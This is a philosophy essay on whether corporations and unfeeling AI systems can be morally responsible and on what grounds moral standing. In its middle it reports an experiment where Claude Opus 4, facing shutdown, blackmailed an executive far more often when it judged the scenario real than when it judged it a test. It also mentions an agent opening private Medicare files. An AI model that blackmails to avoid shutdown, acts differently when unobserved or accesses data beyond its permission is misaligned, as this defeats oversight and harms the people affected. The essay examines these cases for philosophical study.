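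Pettit thinks that if only individuals can be held responsible, there will sometimes be too little blame for the harm done. He mentions the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed because English law at the time required proof that some senior individual was personally guilty. This is a good reason to have laws that can hold companies liable. It is weaker evidence that companies are moral agents, since a court might fine a company simply to make its owners and managers more careful.

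### Whether a company can care

Another objection is that companies have judgements but can't care about anyone. According to Piovarchy, the philosopher Thompson argues that when we blame people, we want them to feel guilty as well as admit fault and pay compensation, and guilt involves an attitude towards a person. A company can accept that it broke a rule and that a worker died, but Thompson thinks it can only have attitudes towards facts like these, so it can't care about the worker himself. On this view, we should treat companies as Strawson thought we should treat people with no moral sense, by managing them rather than quarrelling with them.

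One reply is that caring about someone may just mean valuing them and acting accordingly. On this view, a company that buys safety equipment at the expense of its long-term profits cares about its workers. Thompson could answer that a company might do all that without actually caring about them.

Piovarchy himself would hold companies responsible even if they cannot respond to moral reasons. He imagines a company, ACME, whose constitution forbids it to give the environment any weight when profits are at stake. ACME cuts down the forest around a village in the Amazon and pollutes the groundwater. Under List and Pettit's conditions, ACME seems to have an excuse, because its structure prevents it from considering the reasons to stop or acting on them. Piovarchy thinks the villagers can still blame it, because its conduct expresses the judgement that poisoning their water is no reason to hold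 back. ACME's inability to think otherwise is part of what they object to.

His verdict on ACME is attractive, but his explanation resembles Angela Smith's view of Carl and has the same weakness. People who trampled on grass whose claims they could not understand would not be showing contempt for it. ACME seems different because the people who run it can understand the villagers. They could rewrite the constitution or resign. This suggests that whatever ability ACME has to respond to moral reasons comes from the people inside it, who can suffer and know what suffering is.

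Companies are a poor test of whether a being with no feeling anywhere in it could be responsible. Even if a corporation is not conscious, it has conscious members, as Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, whereas a machine need not have any.

### Floridi and Sanders's low bar

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) set a low bar for artificial agents to count as moral agents. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) explains Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency. An agent is interactive if it responds to its surroundings and affects them. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an external trigger for each change. It is adaptable if experience can change the rules by which it operates. Floridi and Sanders count an agent that meets these criteria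 as a moral agent if it can cause good or evil.

A heating system that learns a household's habits could pass Floridi and Sanders's test for agency. It senses and alters the temperature, switches itself on at six, and changes its schedule when the family starts getting up later. If it learns the wrong schedule and leaves an elderly man in the cold, it has caused harm. Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" when it is the source of some good or evil, and "responsible" only when it also has the right intentions. They would not say that the heating system deserves resentment. But because accountability doesn't require intentions, they can recommend that engineers monitor, modify or delete a harmful program without first deciding whether it has a mind.

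That is sensible advice about which thing in the system needs attention, but it does not explain how a heating system could *owe* an old man a warm room. Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that identifying something as a moral agent means regarding it as a possible target of praise or blame. If a moral agent is a being that others can hold to account for its duties, Véliz is right that the three criteria are not enough.

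Other philosophers set very strict requirements for moral agency. Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, require a moral agent to be self-conscious, to live among other moral agents, to be able to communicate its moral agency and to be alive, though they allow that life need not be biological. A heating system falls far short of these requirements. But they include consciousness from the start because they think no being could have concepts without it. Someone who doubts that consciousness is necessary will want an argument about what exactly it contributes.

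### Whether an unfeeling being could understand harm

Véliz adapts the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Her moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise for breaking them, without feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks it could do a great deal of good and harm, as a hurricane can, but could not be a moral agent.

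Suppose you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that your pain was the zombie's reason for moving, because it has never felt pain and has no idea what you are complaining about. Similarly, a robot might carry a woman's shopping whenever it detects that she is struggling. Her sore arms are a reason for a kind neighbour to help, but Véliz says they only trigger an instruction in the robot.

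The argument that responsibility depends on feeling doesn't require anyone to have felt the same pain as the person they sympathise with. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what other pains are like. But a being that has never felt anything good or bad has no experience from which to sympathise, and what we call its values would be a list of items with numbers attached.

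Véliz's argument has three steps:

1. To be responsible for how it treats others, a being must understand what it is to harm them.
2. No being can understand this unless it has felt something good or bad itself.
3. Zombies and AI systems have never felt anything, so they are not responsible.

Someone might challenge the last step by arguing that some AI systems do feel, but Véliz and Semler disagree about the second step. Semler asks us to imagine helping to build a robot that is meant to be a moral agent but that we cannot make conscious. She argues that we could still give it everything it needs to be a moral agent, including the ability to act, a grasp of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and an understanding of why those reasons matter.

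She first argues that beliefs and desires need not involve any feeling. Someone packing a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard need not feel any longing for it. This matters because Véliz follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs move people to act only when joined by some passion or desire. Many of Hume's present-day followers define a desire as something that combines with beliefs to produce action, and a machine might have desires in that sense. If the robot wants to do what is right and believes that it should help a stranger, Semler thinks it helps for a moral reason.

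She then argues that the robot would lack one part of the concept of pain, the knowledge of how pain feels from the inside. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain can ruin a life and that it is wrong to cause pain for fun. We mostly think about other people's pain in this way too. A blind person has the concept of red, even if there is something about red that they do not know.

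Semler tests for understanding using a set of abilities taken from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a new but similar case. None of these abilities obviously depends on feeling. Véliz expects that machines will only ever follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For instance, a machine told not to make people cry might refuse to vaccinate children. But that mistake comes from following a crude rule, and a machine that understood why vaccination is different would avoid it, even if it felt nothing.

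In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared twelve patients who had never felt physical pain, because of a rare inherited condition, with other people. The patients recognised pain in faces about as well as the others, but tended to underrate the pain of an injury when they could not see or hear how the victim reacted. This is some evidence that people can learn a good deal about a kind of suffering they have not experienced, although they may miss some of it. Véliz could accept both findings, since the patients had presumably been frightened, lonely or sad. No experiment on human beings can show what someone who had never felt bad in any way would understand.

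The grass example supports Véliz, since human pain might baffle an unfeeling machine as much as the grass's claims would baffle us. But the comparison is not quite fair to Semler, whose robot would know far more about pain than we know about the claims of grass. The robot could explain why a broken hip is worse for an old woman who lives alone than for a young man with a family to look after him, while nobody can give even a bad explanation of why stepping on the grass one day would wrong it more than stepping on it another day.

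Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. Suppose a Vulcan promises to look after your child, but leaves her alone by a river because he is busy with an experiment. Véliz's argument would exempt him from responsibility because he has never suffered. Yet he knew the child could drown and what that would mean to you, and he could have stayed. It is hard to deny that he had a duty to stay. Anyone who agrees should reject the second step as Véliz states it, but may still think that the Vulcan's consciousness matters.

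Semler therefore has the better case about duties, but Véliz is more persuasive about resentment. When we resent someone, we want them to see what they did to us, and perhaps to be sorry. A Vulcan or a robot could admit the wrong, put it right and make sure it did not happen again. It is unclear whether that would be all we wanted from an apology. Thompson raised the same question about companies, and neither Semler's account of concepts nor Hills's list of abilities answers it.

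### Whether today's AI systems respond steadily to moral reasons

Even if an unfeeling machine could be responsible, it doesn't follow that any existing machine is. Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems are not even agents in the full sense, because their goals come from their designers and training, and they cannot step back and revise their basic values. They compare these systems to people whose values are the product of an oppressive upbringing.

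As Wolf pointed out, nobody creates their own character, so the origin of a system's values cannot be the whole problem. Responsibility depends on whether the system can notice that a goal is wrong and act differently. When Véliz wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm, only program it, she was thinking of systems that sort job applications or pick out customers for worthless college courses. People now routinely change what a chatbot does by giving it reasons in plain English, but it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is responding to the reasons or to something else about the words.

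An experiment by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) suggests that language models' answers to moral questions often depended on the wording. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to people and to several language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the same choice was worded the opposite way. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should tell a friend the truth and when asked whether you should hide it from her. The people did not show this bias, which the researchers traced to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

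Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2025) tested models that could take actions as well as give advice. In one invented scenario, a model managing a company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, blackmailed him in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so these figures do not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Still, the difference between the two rates resembles the case of Carl, who would have left his neighbour alone if a police officer had been on the landing.

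Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern. A being whose view of a dilemma changes when someone words the question the other way round does not meet this requirement, at least for that sort of dilemma. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, and later ones may do better, but it would be difficult to know why. In a paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them *because of* the considerations that make them acceptable. A model might perform well without being competent by imitating moral reasoning in its training data. Haas and colleagues propose ways to test for competence, but don't claim that any model has it.

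None of this bears directly on feeling, since people who have feelings can be inconsistent and a machine could become consistent without having any. Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious, but they believe it would still have no moral standing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take up the question of moral standing in *Artificial Persons*.

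### Who should answer for a machine

Some writers think we should hold only human beings accountable, however capable machines become. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make this argument about government offices. An office can hold its staff to account because they respond to penalties. A civil servant doesn't want to lose her job or go to prison, partly because she can suffer. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose. Véliz similarly argues that locking a robot in a cell might make a good show but would not punish it.

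Schmitz and Bryson also worry about "ethics sinks", arrangements in which nobody takes responsibility because everyone can blame the machine. They deny that AI makes these inevitable. If nobody can say who approved a decision to stop a family's benefits, somebody designed or bought a system without keeping track. They would require clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check that the system is working properly. They would also keep AI out of any role where it made a public office less legitimate or less able to look after the public's long-term interests.

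These are good rules for institutions, and would be even if some machines were moral agents. One party's guilt doesn't reduce another's. A manager who tells an accountant to falsify the books is no less guilty because the accountant should have refused. So the danger that companies will blame their machines is a reason to hold companies to account, but it doesn't show that the machines could not also be responsible. The argument from penalties is stronger, though it concerns punishment more than duty, since someone who would never need the threat of prison can still have obligations.

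In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and the company answered for it before Australian parliamentarians. Questioning the company does not settle whether the agent itself was responsible. People expect a dog's owner to explain a bite, and a parliament might equally question a hospital's managers after a nurse read patients' records out of curiosity, although the nurse is clearly a moral agent. Managers can change procedures and pay compensation, which is reason enough to question them. To judge the agent itself, we would need to know whether it could recognise that the files were private, and whether it would have left them closed for that reason when it had no sign that anyone was watching.

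## Whether standing depends on the capacity for responsibility

If an unfeeling machine could have duties to us, we might also have duties to it. Many people think of morality as an exchange in which we respect other people's claims and they respect ours. On this view, the capacity for responsibility gives ordinary adults their moral standing, and a being that could never owe anything to anyone has no standing of its own.

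### The reciprocity argument

The philosopher Carl Cohen used an argument of this kind in 1986 to defend medical experiments on animals. Johnson (2021), in *Shifting the Moral Burden*, quotes his claim that anyone who holds rights must be able to understand rules of duty that apply to everyone, including themselves. They must also be able to notice when their own interests conflict with what is just. In its general form, the argument has three premises:

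1. Moral claims exist only within a practice in which beings have obligations to one another.
2. Only a being that can have obligations can take part in this practice.
3. Only those who take part in the practice have claims under it.

It follows that only moral agents have claims on anyone, so nobody can wrong a dog or, it seems, a newborn.

Claims require obligations. If a landslide crushes a house, the owner has no claim against the landslide, because it cannot owe her anything. A claim must therefore be against a moral agent, but it doesn't follow that the being who has the claim must also be one. That conclusion depends on the premise that only participants have claims, which is much less obvious.

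Suppose six couples form a babysitting circle. Each couple looks after the others' children one evening a month, and any couple that never takes a turn has to leave. Only adults belong to the circle, but it exists to look after children, who never take a turn. If a sitter leaves a toddler alone in the bath, she lets down the parents, but she also seems to wrong the toddler.

Alastair Norcross, whom Johnson also quotes, says that full status as a moral patient "is not some kind of reward for moral agency". He is right that the premise about participants needs support, and Immanuel Kant, David Gauthier and Peter Carruthers offer different reasons for accepting something like it.

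### Dignity, bargains and agreements

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things that have a price from beings that have dignity. You can replace a lost umbrella with another just as good, but nothing could replace a person in this way. Kant thought a person's dignity came from her rational nature, especially her autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning. An autonomous person can ask whether everyone could act on the principle she is considering and hold herself to the answer, so she helps make the moral law as well as obeying it.

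Kant connected standing with responsibility because he thought both came from the same capacity. He was not describing a bargain, since an autonomous person has dignity even if she will never do anything for us. Christine Korsgaard reconstructed his argument in the 1990s. If you decide to learn the cello, you take this to be worth doing, and on Korsgaard's account it is worth doing because a rational being has chosen it. You are therefore treating your own capacity for rational choice as a source of value, and consistency requires you to value the same capacity in other people.

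Someone might object that the cello is worth learning because of the music, not because you chose it. Even if the argument survives this objection, it shows only that rational beings matter for their own sake. We would need a further argument to show that nothing else does.

Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) resembles a bargain. Two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart will both do better if they help each other, but the one whose crop ripens first will be tempted to accept help and not return it. Gauthier argued that rational people would agree to limit their pursuit of their own interests, and that morality consists of these limits. He thought they would keep to the agreement because people disposed to cooperate get more chances to do so. He acknowledged that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

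This explains why only participants would have claims, but it also excludes some moral agents. A man who has been too weak to do farm work since birth might understand what he owes his neighbours and never be willing to cheat them, yet be unable to help with the harvest or spoil it. It is hard to see why Gauthier's farmers would owe him anything. If standing depends on what others can gain from a being, the capacity for responsibility isn't enough to give that being standing.

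Carruthers avoids this problem in *The Animals Issue* (1992) by asking what rules rational agents would agree on if none of them had more bargaining power than the rest. He argues that they would protect one another directly but would have no reason to give animals the same protection. He includes babies, however, because he thinks people care too much about their children to keep to an agreement that left them unprotected.

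Jaworska and Tannenbaum report that philosophers disagree about whether people's love for their babies gives us a reason to protect babies for their own sake. It does not seem to. A general rule would protect even a baby whose parents had abandoned him at a hospital, but the reason for the rule would still be that other people love their own babies.

### Rawls's two moral powers

John Rawls also connected standing with responsibility, but his claim was more limited. He thought of society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens, and he based their freedom and equality on two moral powers.

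A *sense of justice* is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them. Someone with a sense of justice will pay her taxes even when she could safely hide her income, because she accepts that the tax is fair. The capacity for *a conception of the good* is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. The same woman would be using this ability if she lost the religious faith she had raised her family in and built the rest of her life around mountaineering.

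People need both powers to cooperate. Having aims of their own gives them something to pursue by cooperating, and a sense of justice lets them see that other people's claims count.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that having these powers is sufficient for a right to equal justice, but left open whether it is necessary, so a being without them might still have that right. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he went further and called the powers both necessary and sufficient for being "a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice". This is a condition for equal citizenship, and anyone who uses his theory to argue that a dog has no standing at all has confused it with a condition for moral standing. Rawls thought that we have duties of compassion and humanity towards animals, although he placed these duties outside justice.

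### Persons who feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar argue that neither of Rawls's two moral powers requires sentience. If they are right, an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in Rawls's sense, with its own claims to justice.

For a machine, the hardest part of having a sense of justice is being able to act *from* fair principles rather than merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls needed this distinction. He worried about citizens who support equal rights while in the minority, then abandon them after winning a majority. These citizens' commitment is unreliable, however strongly they feel about it. We could test a machine's commitment by putting the machine on the winning and losing sides of many simulated votes, which we cannot do with a human. However, the machine might realise it was being tested.

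A conception of the good need not involve feeling either. An artist who devotes her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy still has a view of what makes her life worthwhile. Rawls also did not think that people with stronger feelings had stronger claims. He wanted citizens to have fair shares of things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberty and income. A machine devoted to scientific research could use an income to buy computing time.

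Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also imagine unfeeling machines that have worked fairly alongside us and helped make us all richer. We tell them that they will get no share of the proceeds until we can look inside them and find that they have experiences. The machines could reasonably reply that these are not terms of cooperation. Nobody owes a tractor wages, however much it contributes, but these machines, unlike a tractor, could ask for a justification and accept a fair offer.

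They do not think that any existing AI system has either power. Language models can explain moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, but they do not yet act on them consistently. They call it "presently fanciful" to think that a model could pursue a conception of the good over something like a human lifetime. They expect that these powers would have to come from deliberate design. Artificial persons might also need different rights from ours. For example, it is unclear how many votes a citizen should have if it could make a thousand copies of itself the night before an election.

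The main objection is that nothing can be bad for a being that feels nothing. A spreadsheet is no better off when it shows a profit than when it shows a loss. If a machine is like the spreadsheet, it has no good of its own, even if it can describe one in detail.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that this objection assumes a disputed theory of welfare. It might be good for a machine to achieve its aims or develop its abilities, just as it might have been bad for the novelist to lose her book without finding out. They add that we usually treat people as the authorities on their own good, so it would be paternalistic to tell a machine that can state, defend and revise its aims that none of them is good for it.

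The charge of paternalism is premature. It is paternalistic to tell a monk that he would be better off married, but nobody doubts that his life can go well or badly. We do not know whether things can go well or badly for the machine, and we cannot take its word for it, since a company can also state, defend and revise its aims. The reply about welfare is stronger, but it returns us to the unresolved question of whether a frustrated aim can harm a being with no point of view.

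Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also object that requiring sentience would make a tiny change matter too much. Suppose a machine already had both moral powers, and an upgrade gave it about as much feeling as a shrimp has. It would go at once from having no moral standing to being a full citizen. This is odd, but a small addition can make a large difference when everything else is in place, as when the last signature turns a draft into a contract.

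A follower of Rawls could still say that the state should not take sides in disputes about consciousness when deciding who counts as a citizen. This is a good argument about how a liberal state should behave, but it does not show that an unfeeling machine matters for its own sake. We have good reasons to let companies own property even though they cannot be wronged, and we might one day have good reasons to give equal rights to machines that cannot be wronged either.

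### Infants and disabled people

The reciprocity argument is harder to defend when the beings without duties are human. Doctors once assumed that premature babies were too undeveloped to feel pain. According to Johnson, this changed only a few decades ago, when researchers showed that the babies felt pain during surgery and that leaving it untreated caused serious distress and illness. The discovery was terrible because of what the babies had suffered, and it did not matter that they could owe the surgeons nothing.

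Any test of responsibility strict enough to exclude every animal will also exclude newborns and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. If we relax the test until all these people pass, many animals will pass as well. Someone who bases standing on the capacity for responsibility must therefore deny that we can wrong some human beings, accept that we can wrong many animals, or find another basis for those humans' standing.

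One way is to count potential, as Rawls did for children. He thought that having the capacity for the two powers was enough, even before a child had developed it. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States does not command the army. But we do sometimes treat potential as a reason, as when we give a musical child extra lessons. We also think adults should look after a child's future on her behalf.

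The potential to become a moral agent is a better explanation of why we should educate a child than of why we should not hurt her. A baby with an illness that will kill her within a month will never be a moral agent, yet it is no less wrong to cause her pain. Potential also cannot explain the moral standing of people whose disabilities mean that they will never have the capacity for responsibility.

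Cohen appealed to species instead, saying that human beings' standing depends on the *kind* of being they are, not on whether each individual has the capacity for moral judgement. Jeff McMahan's example of the Superchimps shows why this is unconvincing. Suppose scientists made some chimpanzees as intelligent as people, and these came to outnumber the rest. That level of intelligence would then be normal for chimpanzees. On the species view, an ordinary chimpanzee would gain the standing of a person even though nothing about her had changed.

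Jaworska and Tannenbaum propose that a being can have a sophisticated capacity incompletely. A beginner who slowly picks out notes to learn the piano is already playing it, though incompletely. Similarly, when a father and his baby take turns smiling, the baby is incompletely following a rule, because his father is bringing him up to reason. They extend this to many people who will never learn to reason fully, since that goal can still guide their carers in deciding what to teach them. It does not extend to dogs, because a dog can flourish without learning to reason.

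This explains how a baby could have higher standing than a dog with similar abilities, though Jaworska and Tannenbaum do not claim that it gives the baby full standing. But the explanation still seems to rely on species, because if a disabled adult and a dog have similar abilities, the difference in their standing comes largely from what it means for a human being or a dog to flourish.

### Trustees and the good that animals share

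T. M. Scanlon held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Babies and animals cannot reject principles, but we can imagine a trustee who does so on their behalf. A trustee for premature babies would reject a principle that let surgeons save trouble by operating without pain relief.

Scanlon thought that human infants fall within morality without needing a trustee, since infancy is a stage in the life of a being that will normally come to reason. He took the idea of trustees for animals seriously but did not commit himself to it. He also considered that animals' pain might matter morally even if we owe them no justification.

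Appointing trustees gives plausible answers, but only if we already know who should have one. A trustee for a car could object to rust, and we would ignore her because rust is not bad for the car in a way that matters. A trustee for a baby has something to defend because the baby can suffer. The baby's claim therefore comes from her ability to suffer rather than any ability to reason.

Korsgaard reached a similar conclusion from Kant's starting point, most fully in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). When you have a toothache, you think relief is worth having, and you expect other people to see your pain as a reason to help. You want relief because you are a creature that can suffer, not merely so that you can get back to reasoning. Food, warmth, company and much else that you value are also good for you as an animal. When you pursue these things, you treat the good of an animal as something that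 matters. Korsgaard argues that consistency then requires you to accept that the good of other animals matters too.

Only a rational being can follow this argument or have a duty because of it. But the moral laws that rational beings make can also protect creatures that cannot make such laws. If Korsgaard is right, Kant's theory does not support the premise that only participants have claims.

A more traditional Kantian could answer that your toothache gives other people a reason to help only because you, a rational being, have decided that relief is worth pursuing. This seems backwards. You want the pain to stop because it is bad, and it would be just as bad if you had never thought about whether you wanted it to stop. Someone might also doubt that valuing your own good commits you to valuing anyone else's, but that objection would apply equally to Kant's argument that you must respect other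 people.

### Seeing every patient as someone who can make demands

According to the reciprocity argument, a being must be a moral agent to have standing. Behdadi instead starts from standing and argues that we have reason to ascribe some moral agency to every being that has it.

The argument depends on a distinction between two ways of taking part in moral life. We treat someone as an *addressee* when we make demands of her or blame her, and as an *addressor* when we see her as able to make demands of us. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia lives in a care home. Her carers may ask whether she is clean, well fed and safe. They may also ask what she would say to them about how they treat her, which might make them notice that they talk about her as if she were not in the room.

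Behdadi thinks we can notice some morally important facts about others only if we see them as addressors, beings able to make claims on us. We lose sight of these facts if we take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think only about how to manage or care for someone. We therefore have a reason to see every moral patient as an addressor, though other reasons could outweigh it. We can do this even when the patient cannot speak, as when parents ask what their baby might say, when she is older, about a decision.

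Behdadi finds support in Elizabeth Anderson's account of the campaign against slavery in the United States. White abolitionists often presented slaves as objects of pity, and the debate remained about cruelty and welfare. Black abolitionists demanded respect for themselves, which made it harder to treat slavery as a question of how kind the masters were. But this history is weaker evidence about babies, because these campaigners could make demands, which others had refused to hear, whereas we have to imagine what babies would demand.

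Behdadi gives good advice about how to pay attention to others, but a woman who imagines what her cat would say to her may hear only her own opinions. It is less clear that the argument shows that every patient has any *agency*. Imagining a baby's complaint does not enable the baby to complain, let alone give her duties, and Behdadi accepts that we need not treat every patient as a fit target of blame. The argument also assumes that the baby matters, so it cannot explain her standing.

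### Starting from the duties of agents

Johnson thinks philosophers have spent too long asking what moral patients must be like and should ask instead what moral agents must do. The Cameroonian philosopher Godfrey Tangwa, whom Johnson discusses, argues that the usual approach has suited people who wanted to exploit others, because Europeans could colonise and enslave people with a clear conscience by inventing criteria for being human that their victims did not meet.

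Tangwa's view of responsibility is almost the opposite of Cohen's. He argues that reason and freedom give people burdens rather than privileges. "Human persons are not morally special, they are morally liable," he writes. A saying in his native language, Lamnso', means roughly that a human being is a human being simply by being a human being. On this view, babies and people with severe disabilities do not have to earn anyone's consideration.

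This is a useful corrective, especially when the evidence is uncertain. The surgeons who operated on premature babies should not have waited for proof that the babies could feel. But agents still need to know whom they have duties to. Johnson says that something matters morally if moral agents owe it consideration, but this definition doesn't settle whether they owe any to a sponge.

On one view, people have duties to the members of their communities. A Zulu saying holds that a person is a person through other people. Johnson takes this to include infants and people with dementia, who may not have the duties most adults have but are equally part of a network of relationships. Animals can also belong to communities, including ours. Some African philosophers are less inclusive. Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people *become* persons over time by taking on obligations within a community, so a newborn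 is not yet one. This is closer to the reciprocity argument, although a being could have moral standing before it became a person in Menkiti's sense.

Similarly, the philosopher Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral standing. Jaworska and Tannenbaum object to such views, arguing that a relationship gives reasons only to those in it, whereas a being's standing should give reasons to every moral agent. If a baby mattered only because of her ties to other human beings, a visiting Martian with no such ties would have no reason not to kill her.

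Thaddeus Metz, who works on African ethics, avoids this problem by basing standing on the relationships a being *could* have. He means relationships in which people share a way of life and care about how one another's lives go. A stray dog could be part of one because people could care for it, even if nobody does. The Martian could also care for the human baby, so he has a reason to spare her. Metz gives higher standing to beings that can care for others in return, but a being can matter without that capacity.

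## Where the line falls, and whether there is one

Caring for others, which brings higher standing on Metz's view, comes in degrees. A dog does it a little, a two-year-old more, and most adults more still. Reasoning and self-control also come in degrees, and perhaps feeling does too. We can imagine a long row of creatures, each with very slightly more of the property that grounds standing than the one before it. The first has no moral standing, and the last is a person. If standing begins somewhere along the row, one creature has it and the one before it does not, though the two hardly differ.

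On a threshold view, everyone who has enough of the relevant property has the same moral standing, no matter how much more of it some have. On a scalar view, standing always rises with the property. Defenders of a threshold have to justify the jump in standing at that point, while defenders of a scalar view have to explain how people could be equals when they have the property to different degrees.

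### Points inside a circle

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, defended a threshold with a comparison from geometry. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, because every point within a certain range has it in full. He thought the two moral powers worked the same way. A judge may have a much finer sense of justice than a man who only just understands why he should wait his turn, but if both have the minimum, they have an equal claim to justice.

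The comparison shows that people could be equal in one respect while differing in the capacities behind it, but not why that respect should matter more than the differences. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines a theory on which tall is better than short and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Anyone who accepted this would want to know why a woman of six foot six did not outrank a man just over six feet. The same question arises for Rawls, since some people are more committed to fairness than others, and some are better at working out what is fair. Arneson adds that Rawls doesn't try to say where the minimum lies.

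Rawls's defenders can answer that everyone with enough of the two powers to cooperate has equal status, and that having more of them does not raise it. This answer works better for equal citizenship, which was Rawls's concern, than for moral standing.

Arneson calls the general difficulty the Singer Problem. If humans rank above other animals because of their greater mental capacities, cleverer humans should apparently rank above the rest of us. Peter Singer avoids this by giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. But Arneson points out that if we had to give a toothache to a child or a slightly worse one to a young rat, Singer's principle would have us spare the rat.

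A property that has no degrees can still be too trivial to matter for moral standing. A creature either has one of Frankfurt's second-order volitions or has none. Arneson imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion against its desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. The deer that feel this revulsion have a second-order volition, but nobody would think it made them persons.

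### Refusing to look inside

A polling clerk checks each voter's name and hands her a ballot. Suppose he also gave voters a short reasoning test and offered a second ballot to those who did well. Even the voters who got two might feel that he had no right to test them.

Carter (2011), in *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, builds a defence of equality on this sort of reaction. He argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque. Once we know that someone is above the threshold, we should refuse to measure how far above it she is, because assessing the capacities that make her a moral agent is in some way disrespectful. In an interview, Carter (2021) explains that this reason for ignoring the differences must not assume that people are equals, or the argument would be circular. He also limits it to certain contexts, such as the relationship between a state and its citizens. A music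 teacher, by contrast, has to judge her pupils' abilities and can do so without insulting them.

Carter gives a better reason than Rawls did for ignoring differences above the line. But we can't use Carter's argument to decide where to draw the line, because someone has to examine a person's capacities to find out whether she is above it. When a man with early dementia wants to sell his house, for example, a doctor may need to test whether he understands the sale. Opacity also protects only those who have already qualified. An advocate for a creature just below the line could complain that people examined its capacities closely and then refused to examine anyone else's.

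### More autonomy, more standing

Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that any autonomy gives a being some moral standing, and that more autonomy gives it stronger rights. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a sharp threshold, because if a certain amount of autonomy gives a being rights, it is hard to see why a smaller amount should give it none. A fox that chooses between two routes to a henhouse would have rights, though much weaker ones than a human adult's.

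Kagan also holds that a harm to a person matters more than an equally severe harm to a dog or a cow. Lloyd argues in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that our intuitions support this less than they first seem to. For example, a broken leg may seem worse for a farmer than for a cow, but perhaps only because it disrupts more of the farmer's life, in which case the harms are not equally severe.

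Kagan's view handles the row of creatures well because no step along it is large. But people also differ in autonomy, and the view seems to give more autonomous people a stronger right not to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar result for intelligence as highly at odds with common sense. Kagan eventually recommends using a few broad levels of standing in practice, but someone must then decide where each level begins.

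Someone who liked Kagan's starting point could instead say that any autonomy at all gives a being full and equal standing. Arneson describes a creature with so little brain power that it sets itself only three ends in its life, one every ten years, and each time the end is to have lunch now. If any autonomy is enough, this creature has the same standing as a human adult. That is hard to believe partly because the creature has so little to lose, which is a separate matter from its standing. But it is also hard to believe that choosing to have lunch three times could entitle a being to every protection that people have.

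### Arbitrary lines and vague ones

Many philosophers reply that the threshold is merely vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Floris and Timmer (2025) argue in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status* that this reply fails. They call a threshold arbitrary if we lack good reason to put it at one degree instead of another. They call it vague if, at some degrees, it is indeterminate whether a being has standing, even for someone who knows all the facts about that being.

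The vagueness reply is strongest when it compares moral standing with the right to vote. A minimum voting age of three would be too low and one of thirty too high, and with some thought we might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. Any age we then pick is somewhat arbitrary, but we can accept that. Floris and Timmer think standing is different, partly because more depends on it. A parent can tell a child to come in when it gets dark without saying how dark, but whether someone may kill a being should not depend on such a loose line. They also think that a vague range has boundaries too. One creature falls just inside the range and a very similar one just outside, so the original problem recurs at both ends.

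Another reply is that many all-or-nothing properties depend on others that come in degrees. Water can be more or less cold, but it freezes at a definite point, and a student with a mark between 0 and 100 has either passed or failed. Floris and Timmer answer that physics explains the freezing point and a set of rules explains the pass mark. No law of nature marks the beginning of moral standing, and if convention could settle where it begins, a society could decide that some of its members had none.

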